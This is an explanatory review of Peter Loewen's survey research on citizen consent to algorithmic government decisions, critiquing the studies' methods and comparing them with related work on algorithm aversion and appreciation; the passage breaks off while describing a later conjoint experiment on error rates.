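# Peter Loewen's survey experiments on citizen acceptance of algorithmic government decisions

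## Why Loewen asks whether citizens consent to algorithmic government

Governments have begun to use computers to make some decisions, such as which tax returns to audit or which firms should get a public loan. The political scientist Peter Loewen studies when people will accept such decisions from a machine instead of an official. Loewen is dean of arts and sciences at Cornell University and previously directed the Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy in Toronto. His collaborators on this work are Dario Sidhu, Benjamin Allen Stevens, Beatrice Magistro and Bart Bonikowski.

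Loewen's team reports a survey of the reasons people accept for using algorithms in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024). Loewen also described that survey, together with two experiments, in a lecture to Canadian public servants, available as *Citizen Consent and the Use of AI in Government* (Canada School of Public Service, 2022). The lecture is the only known account of the experiments, and Loewen gives few figures for them.

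### What the surveys ask about, and how

Algorithmic government is the use of algorithms or AI to make, or help make, decisions that public officials would otherwise make. It differs from older "e-government", which lets citizens pay fees or register businesses online but leaves the way government makes decisions much the same. Sidhu and colleagues gave their respondents four examples: whether to audit a person's tax filing, whether to give a small business a government loan, who should go first in a hospital waiting room, and who should get extra financial aid for college or university. Respondents were told that the algorithm would replace a human decision maker in each case. The wording was hypothetical ("a government might use") because EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

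The experiment on existing procedures, by contrast, left the final decision to an official and changed only what the official could use to make it. The studies therefore cover both replacing officials and assisting them, and a person could easily accept one but not the other.

In a 2019 poll that Sidhu and colleagues cite, Europeans chose between two statements. The first was that judgment by algorithms is welcome because algorithms are more objective and treat everyone alike. The second was that algorithms might be objective, but computers making decisions about people made the respondent uneasy. Sixty-four percent chose the second and 16 percent chose the first. The result is hard to interpret because an ordinary poll puts the same question to everyone. Someone who picked the second statement may dislike computers in general, or may have pictured a bad decision, or a very serious one.

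A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read different versions of a text. Suppose half read that an algorithm made a decision, and half read that an administrator made the same decision. With enough respondents, random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in age, politics and everything else. The effect of the decision maker is therefore the average approval in the algorithm group minus the average approval in the administrator group. Loewen's hospital experiment varied the decision as well as the decision maker, which lets him separate dislike of an algorithm from dislike of what it decided. The drawback is a lack of realism, since respondents react to a paragraph on a screen and have nothing at stake.

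The main part of the reasons survey has no such random comparison. Every respondent judged the same eight reasons, and the differences between groups, such as older and younger people, are correlations.

Researchers disagree about whether people usually favor algorithms or humans as decision makers. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to trust or approve of an algorithm less than a human who makes the same decision, sometimes even when the algorithm performs better. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included forecasts and numeric estimates about a visual stimulus. Their name for the effect, algorithm appreciation, is still used.

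Unlike a forecaster who gets advice from an algorithm, a taxpayer whom an algorithm selects for an audit can't ignore it. But Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, found that consumers also preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, because of cost, speed and accuracy.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis meant to reconcile the two literatures, covering more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to a summary from MIT Sloan. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They are averse to it when they think it is less capable. On this account, acceptance depends on the task and on how capable people think the AI is, so results from hospitals or immigration offices may not apply to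 tax audits.

### The case for automating some decisions

Loewen thinks governments should probably automate more than they do, and he opens the lecture with his reasons.

Loewen starts from the growing complexity of government. Each year's new laws and programmes add another layer to the administrative state, and an organisation that keeps growing more complex should at some point look for ways to simplify. Officials also make an enormous number of decisions, and people are inconsistent, biased and prone to drift from the aims of the policy. But people are good at judgment, so Loewen would automate the routine decisions and keep officials' time for those that need judgment or involve a moral question.

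Loewen argues that a procedure can look fair and still produce worse decisions than a machine would. His example is the US system for veterans' benefits. Veterans who appeal a decision get a hearing before a human judge, which seems fair, but there are so many appeals that a judge can spend only about five minutes on each.

The last argument for automation is that officials have little chance to learn from their decisions, because an official who decides quickly and moves on to the next file rarely finds out whether the decision turned out well. This probably describes busy offices accurately, but it only partly supports automation, because an algorithm needs the same record of outcomes to learn from, and an agency that started keeping one could also show it to its staff.

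Consistency can also do harm, because a consistent system repeats its mistakes. Wendy Wong, a University of Toronto political scientist who joined Loewen for the discussion after the lecture, cited the Netherlands, where errors in automated welfare decisions penalised thousands of people or more before anyone corrected them. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of the Austrian employment agency's plan to score job-seekers by their chance of finding work. The algorithm gave lower scores to women and people with disabilities, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority declared it illegal.

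Loewen concedes that algorithmic government has several limits. Supervision is harder when a machine makes decisions faster than anyone can audit them. Delegation also creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which whoever delegates a task cannot fully watch whoever carries it out, so the results can drift from what was wanted. Loewen thinks algorithms that keep learning may worsen this problem, because nobody can see how their way of deciding has changed. Citizens also reasonably want justifications, which officials may be unable to give when an algorithm is opaque. Finally, large governments struggle to get any new technology into the daily work of their staff. Loewen considers a fifth limit more important than these four.

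### Why consent, and what kind of claim it is

The fifth limit is citizen consent, Loewen's term for citizens' agreement, on reflection, to the way government makes its decisions. His argument for its importance in the Canada School of Public Service lecture goes roughly like this:

1. Democracies work better than other systems because citizens can, over time, rein in a government that goes too far and push one that does too little. They needn't be perfect supervisors for this to work.
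2. A government that changes on a large scale how it makes decisions therefore depends, in the long run, on citizens' agreement to the change.
3. An indifferent majority is not enough. Imagine that most people don't care whether government uses algorithms, but 10, 15 or 20 percent care deeply. That minority can rouse wider opposition. It is also what political scientists call an issue public, a group defined by an issue it really cares about, and government has to win consent from such groups one by one.
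4. Opposition uses up attention. A department in the public spotlight can slow down for a long time, and good programmes sometimes stop altogether.

Loewen asks his audience to imagine this minority of 10 to 20 percent, but he gives no measurement of it. The reasons survey can't measure it either, because respondents could mark a reason acceptable, unacceptable or "not sure" but could not say how much they cared.

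The argument seems to show that getting consent would be wise for government, rather than morally required. Steps 3 and 4 concern the consequences of opposition, and they would hold even if the objectors were completely wrong. They also weaken when nobody notices the algorithm. Loewen said in the discussion that governments use algorithms in more places than people think, and an algorithm that no one has heard of provokes no issue public. Secrecy would violate a moral requirement to get consent, but under the prudential argument it looks more like a way to avoid opposition.

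Step 1 comes closer to a moral claim, but it is still about what makes democracies function. The lecture states the moral premise, that government "ought to" make such changes with citizens' consent, without arguing for it separately. Sidhu and colleagues leave the matter open, writing that consent "will be – or at least, should be" necessary. Surveys can help test the forecast that consent will be necessary, but they can't do much to establish whether it should be.

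The forecast is also weak because public opposition is not the only thing that can hold back such systems. In the Austrian case, a regulator applying the law ruled against the algorithm. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai argue for automation much as Loewen does, by pointing to human error and bias. They take the prudential position without using the language of consent, advising administrators to consider whether a planned use will cause public or legal controversy and to plan accordingly.

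For the moral version, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish descriptive from normative legitimacy. A decision maker has descriptive legitimacy if the public believes its power is rightful, and normative legitimacy if its power meets the conditions that make it morally permissible. They grant that descriptive legitimacy has instrumental value because automated systems need public support to keep running, which is more or less Loewen's steps 3 and 4. But they argue that consent makes power rightful only if it is informed and voluntary. People often don't know that an algorithm is judging them, and many, such as defendants whom a court scores for risk, could not go elsewhere if they did. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems, and they put more hope in democratic authorisation, meaning decision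 procedures in which each citizen has equal influence.

By that standard, even 90 percent approval in a survey would not make an audit algorithm rightful. Loewen has a partial reply, because he never equates consent with poll answers. He said in the discussion that it makes little sense just to poll people when the goal is an informed public. He suggested standing citizen juries, in which ordinary people would learn enough about data and AI to approve or refuse particular uses, much as a university's ethics board does with research. Such a jury would be informed, but it would not make the arrangement voluntary for the person whose file the algorithm handles, so it looks closer to authorisation by representatives than to consent.

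Wong shared Loewen's concern for the minority, but for a different reason. Loewen argues that the 10 to 20 percent matter because they can make trouble, while Wong worried about people already at risk of harm, who may be the least able to resist what government decides. A department that followed only Loewen's prudential argument would listen to the people who can make trouble and could safely ignore the vulnerable people who can't. His argument therefore gives governments a good reason to find out what citizens think before they automate. To show that governments have a duty to obtain consent, he would also need a premise about what they owe people who cannot make trouble for them.

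### The four obstacles and the studies behind them

Loewen's research identifies four obstacles to consent. Citizens accept many reasons for using algorithms but don't strongly support any coherent set of them. They rate algorithmic changes below existing government procedures. Their trust in algorithms develops independently of how well the algorithms perform. Opposition is higher among people who fear the broader effects of automation and AI, such as job losses.

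The evidence comes from online surveys with broadly representative samples in 18 countries: Canada, the United States, Australia and 15 in Europe.

| Study | Where | Fieldwork | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for using algorithms | Canada and 15 European countries | May–June 2019 (Canada), March–April 2020 (Europe), according to Sidhu and colleagues | *Journal of Public Policy*, May 2024 |
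| Algorithms added to existing procedures | Canada | 2018, according to Loewen's lecture | Lecture only |
| Hospital decision | "Anglo-American" countries and Europe | 2018 and spring 2020, according to Loewen's lecture | Lecture only |

Loewen dated the surveys in Canada, the United States and Australia to 2018, but Sidhu and colleagues date their Canadian survey of 1,995 people to May and June 2019. An earlier Public Policy Forum report, *Automation, AI and Anxiety* (2019), gives the same dates for a Canadian survey of the same size. Loewen may have been describing an earlier survey, or he may have misremembered the year.

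The Canada School of Public Service put the recording of the lecture online on 24 May 2022, but judging by the moderator's remarks, the live event took place between 5 November and Monday 13 December, which fits 2021. Loewen told the audience that the data would become public "at some point". The replication files for the reasons survey are now available, but there is no sign of a paper on the experiments. Sidhu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists only the reasons article, and Bonikowski's publication page at NYU lists several papers with Loewen on automation and politics but neither experiment.

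All of this fieldwork took place before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when AI was something most people had only read about. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and to a fresh sample of similar size in mid-2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 percent. This comparison can't prove that chatbots caused the change, but it does make the acceptance levels from 2019 and 2020 a doubtful guide to the present. The gap between algorithms and officials in the experiments could have widened or narrowed, because opinions of officials may have changed too.

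## Which reasons for using algorithms citizens accept

The reasons survey shows how many people accept each reason and which people accept more of them. Sidhu and colleagues assigned nothing at random in it, so the results can't show whether support for an algorithm would rise if government gave one reason instead of another.

The analysis covers 16,911 complete responses, 1,876 from Canada in 2019 and 15,035 from 15 European countries in spring 2020. Respondents belonged to commercial online panels. The researchers set quotas for age, gender and region, and in Europe also for education, so the samples would resemble the populations on those traits. But people who answer online surveys are probably more at ease with computers than people who don't, and quotas can't correct for that.

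### The eight reasons and the answers

The survey's introduction told respondents that governments were turning to algorithms and AI to improve their work. It defined an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out instead of a human decision maker. But in three of the four examples, "an official might use an algorithm to decide", which sounds more like assisting officials than replacing them. Some respondents may have pictured an official with a new tool, which may have made them more lenient.

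Sidhu and colleagues sort the eight reasons into two groups:

- **Efficiency (five reasons):** to make decisions faster, to make better use of government money, to reduce fraud against the government, to reduce the number of officials, and to cut the costs of government.
- **Fairness (three reasons):** to keep a recipient's gender, ethnicity or wealth from influencing decisions, to keep officials' biases from influencing them, and to make decisions more consistent and less "random".

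Seven of the eight reasons had majority support. Reducing fraud had the most support, at 64 percent, and faster decisions had the least, at 47 percent. Respondents accepted 4.44 reasons on average, and 55.6 percent accepted at least five. But 19 percent accepted all eight and another 19 percent accepted none.

The groups that accepted all eight reasons or none are much larger than they would be if people weighed each reason separately. If everyone had a 55.5 percent chance of accepting each reason, the average rate, and judged each one independently, fewer than 1 person in 100 would accept all eight (0.555⁸ ≈ 0.009) and about 1 in 650 would accept none. Many respondents therefore seem to have reacted to the general idea of algorithms in government, and the particular reason made only a modest difference. Some may also have clicked down one column without reading.

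The same pattern casts some doubt on the division into efficiency and fairness. Sidhu and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a group of questions, with 1 being perfect consistency. It is 0.88 for all eight reasons, 0.82 for the efficiency reasons and 0.72 for the fairness reasons. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but a standard formula links them to the average correlation *r* between pairs of answers. For *k* questions, alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Solving for *r* gives about 0.48 for the full set, 0.48 for efficiency and 0.46 for fairness, so the average correlation is about as high for the full set as for each group. If efficiency and fairness were separate attitudes, it would be lower for the full set, because answers would correlate more strongly within each group than between groups.

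Loewen's Canadian figures, from the Canada School of Public Service lecture, support the same conclusion. About 60 percent of Canadians accepted most of the efficiency reasons and most of the fairness reasons, while about 20 percent accepted a majority of neither. Around 10 percent accepted a majority of the efficiency reasons alone, and apparently about as many did so for fairness alone. This seems to conflict partly with Loewen's first obstacle, that citizens don't strongly support any coherent set of reasons, because most of these Canadians supported both sets. However, the survey did not measure how strongly they supported them.

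### What an accepted reason is worth

Sidhu and colleagues count "not sure" and skipped answers as refusals, which they defend as a stricter test of acceptance. This is reasonable for the headline figure. If 55.6 percent accept a majority of reasons even under this test, outright opposition must be smaller than the remaining 44.4 percent. But the coding weakens their description of the public as polarised. It puts someone who answered "not sure" eight times in the same 19 percent as someone who rejected all eight reasons, and a public split between supporters and the undecided is quite different from one split between supporters and opponents.

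As a check, Loewen and his coauthors scored "acceptable" as +1, "not sure" as 0 and "unacceptable" as −1 and repeated the regressions. The results did not change in substance, so the original coding does not explain the differences between groups such as men and women. The check does not show how many of the 19 percent are opponents.

A more serious problem is that all eight reasons are *for* using algorithms. Respondents could not weigh them against an objection, such as the difficulty of explaining a decision or correcting a mistake. Loewen says in the lecture that reasons for opposing a policy carry much more weight in politics than reasons for supporting it. If he is right, the survey left out the more influential reasons. Many people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, and listing eight worthy aims, each with an "acceptable" option beside it, makes that more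 likely.

A person can think that catching fraud is a good reason to use an algorithm and still oppose the algorithm because it makes too many mistakes or because nobody can appeal. The survey had no question about whether government should adopt any of the four example systems. The number of reasons people accept doesn't show how strongly they would support a system either. Someone who accepts only fraud reduction, but cares about it a great deal, might support a new audit algorithm more firmly than someone who accepts all eight reasons but cares little about any of them. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reason could be enough to win support. They suggest conjoint experiments, which vary several features of an option at once, to measure how much each reason matters.

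The form of the question also matters. In the 2019 poll, only 16 percent of Europeans chose algorithms over humans, but Sidhu and colleagues didn't ask respondents to choose between them, and a majority accepted most of the reasons. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research mainly from North America and Europe, that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when. The 55.6 percent is probably best read as the share of people who are open to most of the arguments for algorithmic government when they hear no arguments against it.

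### Who accepts more reasons

Sidhu and colleagues compared groups of people using a multilevel linear regression. The model uses age, gender, education, income, left-right position and populist attitudes to predict how many reasons each person accepts, with a separate baseline for each country. Each coefficient is the difference in that number associated with one trait among people who are alike on the others.

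The scale for accepted reasons runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all eight), so multiplying a coefficient by eight converts it into a number of reasons. The coefficient for age is 0.15, so the oldest respondent would accept 1.2 more reasons (0.15 × 8) than the youngest if they were otherwise alike.

| Comparison | Difference on the 0–1 scale | Difference in reasons out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest and youngest respondent | 0.15 more | 1.2 more |
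| High and low education | 0.08 more | 0.64 more |
| Low income and higher income | 0.08 fewer | 0.64 fewer |
| Women and men | 0.04 fewer | 0.32 fewer |

These are fairly small differences. The gap between women and men amounts to one extra accepted reason for every three people.

The age result is surprising. Sidhu and colleagues cite Dutch research in which older people found automated decisions less useful and riskier. In a 2023 Ipsos poll of 31 countries, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), young people were generally more hopeful about AI. For example, 59 percent of Generation Z expected it to improve their entertainment, compared with 40 percent of baby boomers. People with more education and income were also more hopeful, which agrees with the reasons survey, so only the age results conflict. Loewen guesses that older people may know less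 about the harm algorithms can do. They may also have been thinking more about government than about technology, and fraud and waste may bother them more. That can't be the whole explanation, because older people also accepted more of the fairness reasons.

The income result matters more for policy. Loewen says in the lecture that people with low incomes often deal with government decisions. If so, the people whose cases algorithms would handle most often are among the least willing to accept the reasons for using them.

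### Left, right and populism

Neither left-right position nor populism makes a discernible difference to the total number of reasons people accept. But when Sidhu and colleagues analyse the efficiency and fairness reasons separately, people on the right accept more of the efficiency reasons and people on the left accept more of the fairness reasons, which roughly cancel out in the total. This is the best evidence that respondents distinguish efficiency from fairness, even though most accept or refuse both kinds of reason.

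It's less clear that the split is about algorithms. Two of the efficiency reasons are to reduce the number of officials and to cut the cost of government, which people on the right often want however it is done. A survey about reasons for closing regional offices might well find the same split.

The lecture and the published article give different results on populism. In the lecture, Loewen said that people with more populist views were more likely to support the efficiency reasons and no more likely to support the fairness reasons. In the article, people with anti-elite attitudes are *less* supportive of the fairness reasons, and no extra support for efficiency is reported. In both versions, populists lean towards efficiency relative to fairness. The statistical model changed between the two, from an ordinary regression to one with country baselines, and Loewen and his coauthors also had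 to reconcile slightly different measures of populism from Canada and Europe. Either change could have affected the result. The published version deserves more weight, but a finding that shifts like this is probably not very robust.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that populists care less about fairness, particularly when it concerns minorities. This may be true of the fairness reason that mentions gender, ethnicity and wealth. But another fairness reason is to keep officials' biases out of decisions, which should appeal to people who distrust officials. Separate results for the three fairness reasons would help to settle whether the suggestion is right.

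Loewen and his coauthors go beyond their data when they conclude that governments could win support by matching their reasons to their audience. A right-leaning respondent who rates cost savings as an acceptable reason may already have favored the algorithm, or may still oppose it after a minister mentions the savings. To test whether the reason changes support, researchers would have to describe the same system to everyone, randomly vary the reason given for it, and then ask whether people support it.

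### Do individual traits explain the differences between countries?

The share of people accepting at least five reasons ranges from 44.3 percent in France to 67.2 percent in Italy. It is below half only in France, Denmark, Norway and French-speaking Belgium. The share accepting none is highest in Denmark, at 27.3 percent, and lowest in Canada, at 9.4 percent. Loewen also reports that Canadians were more accepting than Europeans of every reason, but the Canadian survey took place a year earlier, before the pandemic, and used different panels.

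Sidhu and colleagues argue that individual traits such as age, education, gender and income explain most of the variation between countries. Their evidence is that only about 2 percent of the total variance in people's answers is between countries, a share called the intraclass correlation. People within any one country therefore differ from each other far more than the average Dane differs from the average Italian.

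But the 2 percent measures only how large the differences between countries are, so it can't show where they come from. To show that individual traits explain them, one would estimate the variance between countries without the traits in the model and then with them, and see how far it shrinks. If it fell from 2 percent of the total to 0.5 percent, the traits would account for about three quarters of that variance, and if it didn't fall, they would account for none.

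A large drop seems unlikely given the published coefficients. The youngest and oldest respondents, who were presumably 60 or 70 years apart, differ by 1.2 reasons. At that rate, a ten-year difference in average age between two countries would account for only about 0.2 reasons, and few if any of these countries differ that much in average age. The gap between France and Italy is probably more than one reason. Differences in education and income could explain a little more of it, but they seem unlikely to explain the rest.

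The 2 percent of variance that lies between countries is not negligible. The average acceptance rate and the correlation between answers imply that the number of reasons a person accepts has a standard deviation of about 2.9. Two percent of that variance corresponds to a standard deviation between countries of about 0.4 reasons, slightly more than the gap between women and men that the authors call "substantively notable". By the same calculation, gender explains about 0.3 percent of the total variance and age about 1 percent. Most of the variation is between individuals, but the traits in the model explain little of it. It also remains unclear why Italians accept more reasons than the French.

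A later survey led by Loewen, with nearly 24,000 responses from 21 countries in October and November 2023, included questions on AI in justice and immigration. But the headline results in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* concern AI in general. Half of respondents support its development, and France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom are the most negative. Canadians' negative views are a reason for caution about the high acceptance found in Canada in 2019, although the questions were different.

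### Fear of losing jobs to AI

Loewen's evidence for the fourth obstacle also comes from survey correlations. In every country his team examined, people who worried more about losing jobs to automation and AI were less supportive of algorithmic government. So were people who expected these technologies to increase inequality or limit social mobility. Loewen thinks populist politicians could combine these fears with distrust of government to build wider opposition.

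The correlation is consistent across countries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, but it doesn't show that fear of job loss causes the opposition. A general dislike of new technology could produce both the fear and the opposition. So could a low income, since people with low incomes accept fewer reasons and may well worry more about work. The opposition could also cause the fear, if people who dislike having a computer judge their tax return come to expect the worst of AI elsewhere.

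The Canadian survey gives some support to the idea of a general attitude. The Public Policy Forum report on it found that people's expectations of job loss did not match how exposed their own jobs were, and that people regularly underestimated their exposure. Fear of job loss is therefore a poor guide to who is likely to lose a job, and it may partly reflect a person's general attitude toward AI. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a random half of respondents a credible forecast of job losses before asking everyone about algorithms in government.

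The political threat was also only a possibility in 2019. The Public Policy Forum report linked fear of job loss to populism and to nativism, the belief that a country should put its native-born people first. But it found no clear link between this fear and how Canadians planned to vote, or which party they thought would best manage technological change.

Loewen and his colleagues have since found signs of a partisan divide over AI and the economy. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians judged generative AI and offshoring under different combinations of job and price changes. Respondents cared about prices at least as much as about jobs. They preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was especially strong among Democrats, while the views of Republicans and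 Canadians were more varied.

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by largely the same team, is about who people believe wins and loses from AI. The researchers asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on prices, product quality, work and similar matters, then grouped them statistically by their pattern of answers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that this produced four types of belief. A significant part of the public sees AI as a threat that will harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These people prefer policies that delay job losses to ones that help workers adapt, and the beliefs already divide voters along party lines.

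Neither study asked about government decisions. A Democrat who prefers AI to offshoring may still object to an algorithm that chooses whom to audit, and a Republican who worries about jobs may still like the idea of fewer officials. In the reasons survey, respondents on the left and right disagreed about which reasons justified government use of algorithms, but they accepted nearly the same number of reasons.

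## Two experiments that compare algorithms with existing procedures and human officials

In two experiments, Loewen had respondents weigh an algorithm against an alternative, which the reasons survey had not done. One compared algorithms with the procedures government already uses, and the other compared an algorithm with a human administrator who made exactly the same decision. The algorithm did worse in both. Only the direction of each result is clear, because Loewen's Canada School of Public Service lecture showed the results as charts without giving their averages, effect sizes, margins of error or sample sizes.

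### Algorithms added to existing procedures

The first experiment, in Canada, covered decisions about which immigrants to select, which small businesses should get a loan, and which tax returns to audit. Loewen's team described how government makes each decision now, with a person deciding at the end of the process. They also described possible changes that would keep the official but provide better information or a better way of using it.

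The immigration chart has four bars, labeled "Algorithm Questionnaire", "Higher score", "Lottery" and "None". Loewen did not explain the labels, but presumably "None" is the existing procedure and the other three are the changes. He reported that all three changes had less support than the existing procedure, and that the same was true for loans and tax audits.

The lottery is an odd item on this list, because drawing names at random doesn't improve the use of information and few people would call it an algorithmic innovation. But it could be a useful comparison. If Canadians disliked the questionnaire about as much as the lottery, they may have been resisting change of any kind. If support fell by, say, 3 points for the questionnaire and 30 for the lottery, Loewen's summary would still be true, but people would be almost indifferent to the change that most resembles what governments do.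 We can't tell these cases apart without the effect sizes.

It is also unclear whether the same people rated both the existing procedure and a change to it, or separate random groups rated each. People who see both can compare them, which may make them more critical of the change.

The algorithmic versions were less popular than the current ones even when the algorithm only assisted an official, who made the final decision.

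### Is this status quo bias?

Loewen attributes the result to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer an option simply because it is the existing one. He says that support for either of two policies rises if you call it the status quo, which suggests testing for the bias by varying which policy gets that label. But in the Canadian experiment, the existing procedure was always the one without the change.

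The experiment measures only the combined effect of including an algorithm and of the procedure being new. A 10-point drop in support could mean that people dislike algorithms and don't mind change, or the reverse. It could even mean that the algorithm raises support by 5 points while the change lowers it by 15. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tell some respondents that the algorithm is already in use and that government proposes to go back to officials alone.

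Preferring the existing procedure may also be reasonable. Canadians have some idea of how well it works and no experience of the proposed one, and any change costs money and causes some mistakes at first.

An American experiment comes close to the test that Loewen's lacks. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch gave 3,971 online workers one of four imaginary decisions about themselves: a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a traffic fine or a place in a clinical trial. The survey randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as decision maker, described how the two compared, and then offered a switch. When the two were equally cheap and equally fast, people chose as follows:

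| Decision maker first assigned | Chose the human | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 72% | 28% |
| Algorithm | 52% | 48% |

People favored the human by 44 points when they started with a human, but by only 4 when they started with an algorithm. The average of the two gaps, 24 points, is a preference for humans that doesn't depend on the starting point. The other 20 points of the first gap come from the starting point. So both explanations seem to be right, and about equally important.

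This split may not carry over to Canada. A default that a survey has just assigned is much weaker than a procedure that government has used for decades, and the algorithm in the American study replaced the human completely. The default also had much less effect when people learned about errors. When the human had a high error rate and the algorithm a low one, 72 percent of those who started with the human switched.

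Support for the existing procedure can also depend on who is in charge of it. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 on whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump first appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and Joe Biden reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully present Powell as either party's choice. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher when respondents read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. The researchers estimate that support rose by more than 45 percent among people whose view of Powell the text changed. The effect across all respondents must be smaller, since some people ignored the text or already knew who had appointed Powell.

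The AI was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how people saw the human alternative. Most immigration officers and tax auditors are not political appointees, so party probably matters less for them. But the finding makes it hard to believe Loewen's claim that citizens will *always* rate an algorithmic change below the status quo. If people distrust the officials who make a decision now, they may see a change as an improvement.

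### The surgeon and the six patients

The second experiment avoids comparing a new system with an old one, because respondents read the same story about either an administrator or an algorithm already doing the job. In the algorithm version, a hospital assigns surgeons to patients using an algorithm, described as "a computer trained to make decisions automatically". A surgeon is already treating one critically ill patient when another five people come in needing care. If the algorithm reassigns the surgeon, the current patient will die and the five will live. Otherwise, the reverse will happen.

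The vignette then ends with one of the two decisions. Loewen calls moving the surgeon the utilitarian choice, because it saves the most lives. The other choice is deontological, meaning that it follows a duty (here, not to abandon a patient) even when breaking it would save more people.

Each respondent read one of four versions at random. The decision maker was either an algorithm or an administrator, and the surgeon either moved or stayed. Comparing the algorithm versions with the administrator versions shows the effect of the decision maker, and comparing the versions in which the surgeon moved with those in which the surgeon stayed shows the effect of the decision. The design can also show whether the effects depend on each other, for example whether people object to an algorithm only when it sacrifices someone.

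Loewen's team looked at three outcomes:

- **Agreement:** whether respondents agreed with the decision.
- **Future trust:** whether they would trust the decision maker to make similar decisions in the future.
- **Conditional future trust:** whether people who agreed with the decision would still trust an algorithm less than an administrator.

In Canada, the United States and Australia, respondents agreed more with moving the surgeon than with leaving the surgeon in place. They agreed less with either decision when an algorithm made it. Their future trust did not depend on which decision was made, but they were much less likely to trust an algorithm.

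The European results were largely the same, except that moving the surgeon also affected future trust somewhat. Loewen showed the third outcome only for Europe, where even people who agreed with the decision trusted the algorithm less. The European fieldwork was done in spring 2020, when hospitals in several of these countries were short of staff and beds because of Covid-19. Those shortages might be why the decision mattered more there, but the countries also differ in many other ways.

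### Does trust form independently of performance?

Loewen concludes that trust in algorithms develops independently of how well they perform, and that people are much less forgiving of algorithms than of humans. The experiment supports the narrower claim that after reading about a single decision, people trust an algorithm less than an administrator, whichever decision they read about.

The main problem is that the vignette doesn't vary performance. Both decision makers know exactly who will live and who will die, and neither makes an error. The versions differ in a moral choice on which thoughtful people disagree, so respondents who ignore that choice when deciding how much to trust the decision maker in future aren't ignoring evidence of incompetence. People also usually judge performance from a record, such as how many of 1,000 surgical assignments went wrong. They could learn little from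 one decision, even if it were clearly a mistake.

To support the claim that people forgive algorithms less, Loewen would need to show that a decision people disliked lowered their trust in the algorithm more than their trust in the administrator, but he didn't report that comparison. And if the decision made no difference to future trust in Canada, the United States and Australia, there was no average drop to compare. A simpler explanation is that people trusted the algorithm less from the start. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody rated the decision makers before the decision.

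The average can also hide strong reactions. Suppose 60 percent of people want the surgeon to move and 40 percent don't, and each person's trust rises by one point after a decision they like and falls by one point after a decision they dislike. Moving the surgeon then raises average trust by 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4), and leaving the surgeon in place lowers it by 0.2. The averages differ by only 0.4 points, even though each person's trust differs by 2 points depending on the decision.

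Comparing only people who agreed with the decision does not reliably solve this, because it breaks the random assignment. Agreement was itself lower when the algorithm decided. If 70 of every 100 people agreed with the administrator and only 60 with the algorithm, the administrator group would include 10 extra people who accept the decision from a human but would reject it from a machine. Their counterparts would be missing from the algorithm group. If the missing people are the ones who most distrust algorithms, the comparison understates the trust gap, but other differences between the groups could make it overstate the gap.

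A better method is to ask people what should happen before telling them what the decision maker chose. Myers and Everett (2025) did this in the first of four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. In the first study, 1,008 people in the UK read moral dilemmas, gave their own view, and then saw advice from either a human expert or an AI. The advice was either to sacrifice one person for the greater good or to refuse.

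Participants trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice, even after Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. This supports Loewen's basic result with a sounder comparison. But trust in the AI also depended on what it recommended. Agreement with the advice strongly predicted trust, and they found no clear sign that it mattered less for the AI than for the human.

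One finding is closer to Loewen's idea of reputation. After advice they agreed with, participants were less confident that they would agree with the AI's next piece of advice than with the human's. They seem to have been more likely to see good advice as a fluke when it came from an AI. If citizens think of government algorithms the same way, an agency using one would need a longer run of good decisions to earn the same confidence as human officials.

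Participants were also more likely to favor sacrificing one person when the death was a side effect of saving more people (about 70 percent) than when it was the means of saving them (42 percent). An example of the second type is smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a hiding place. Moving a surgeon belongs to the first type, which probably helps explain why Loewen's respondents tended to approve.

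### What happens when people know the error rates

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested performance directly with about 9,000 Americans. In their conjoint experiment, each respondent saw ten pairs of decision makers who either released defendants before trial or approved bank loans. In some pairs a human faced an algorithm. Each decision maker came with three randomly chosen figures:

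- the crime rate among defendants it released by mistake, or the default rate on loans it granted
- the percentage of white people it wrongly jailed or refused a loan
- the same percentage for minorities

The difference between the last two percentages measures unfairness between groups.

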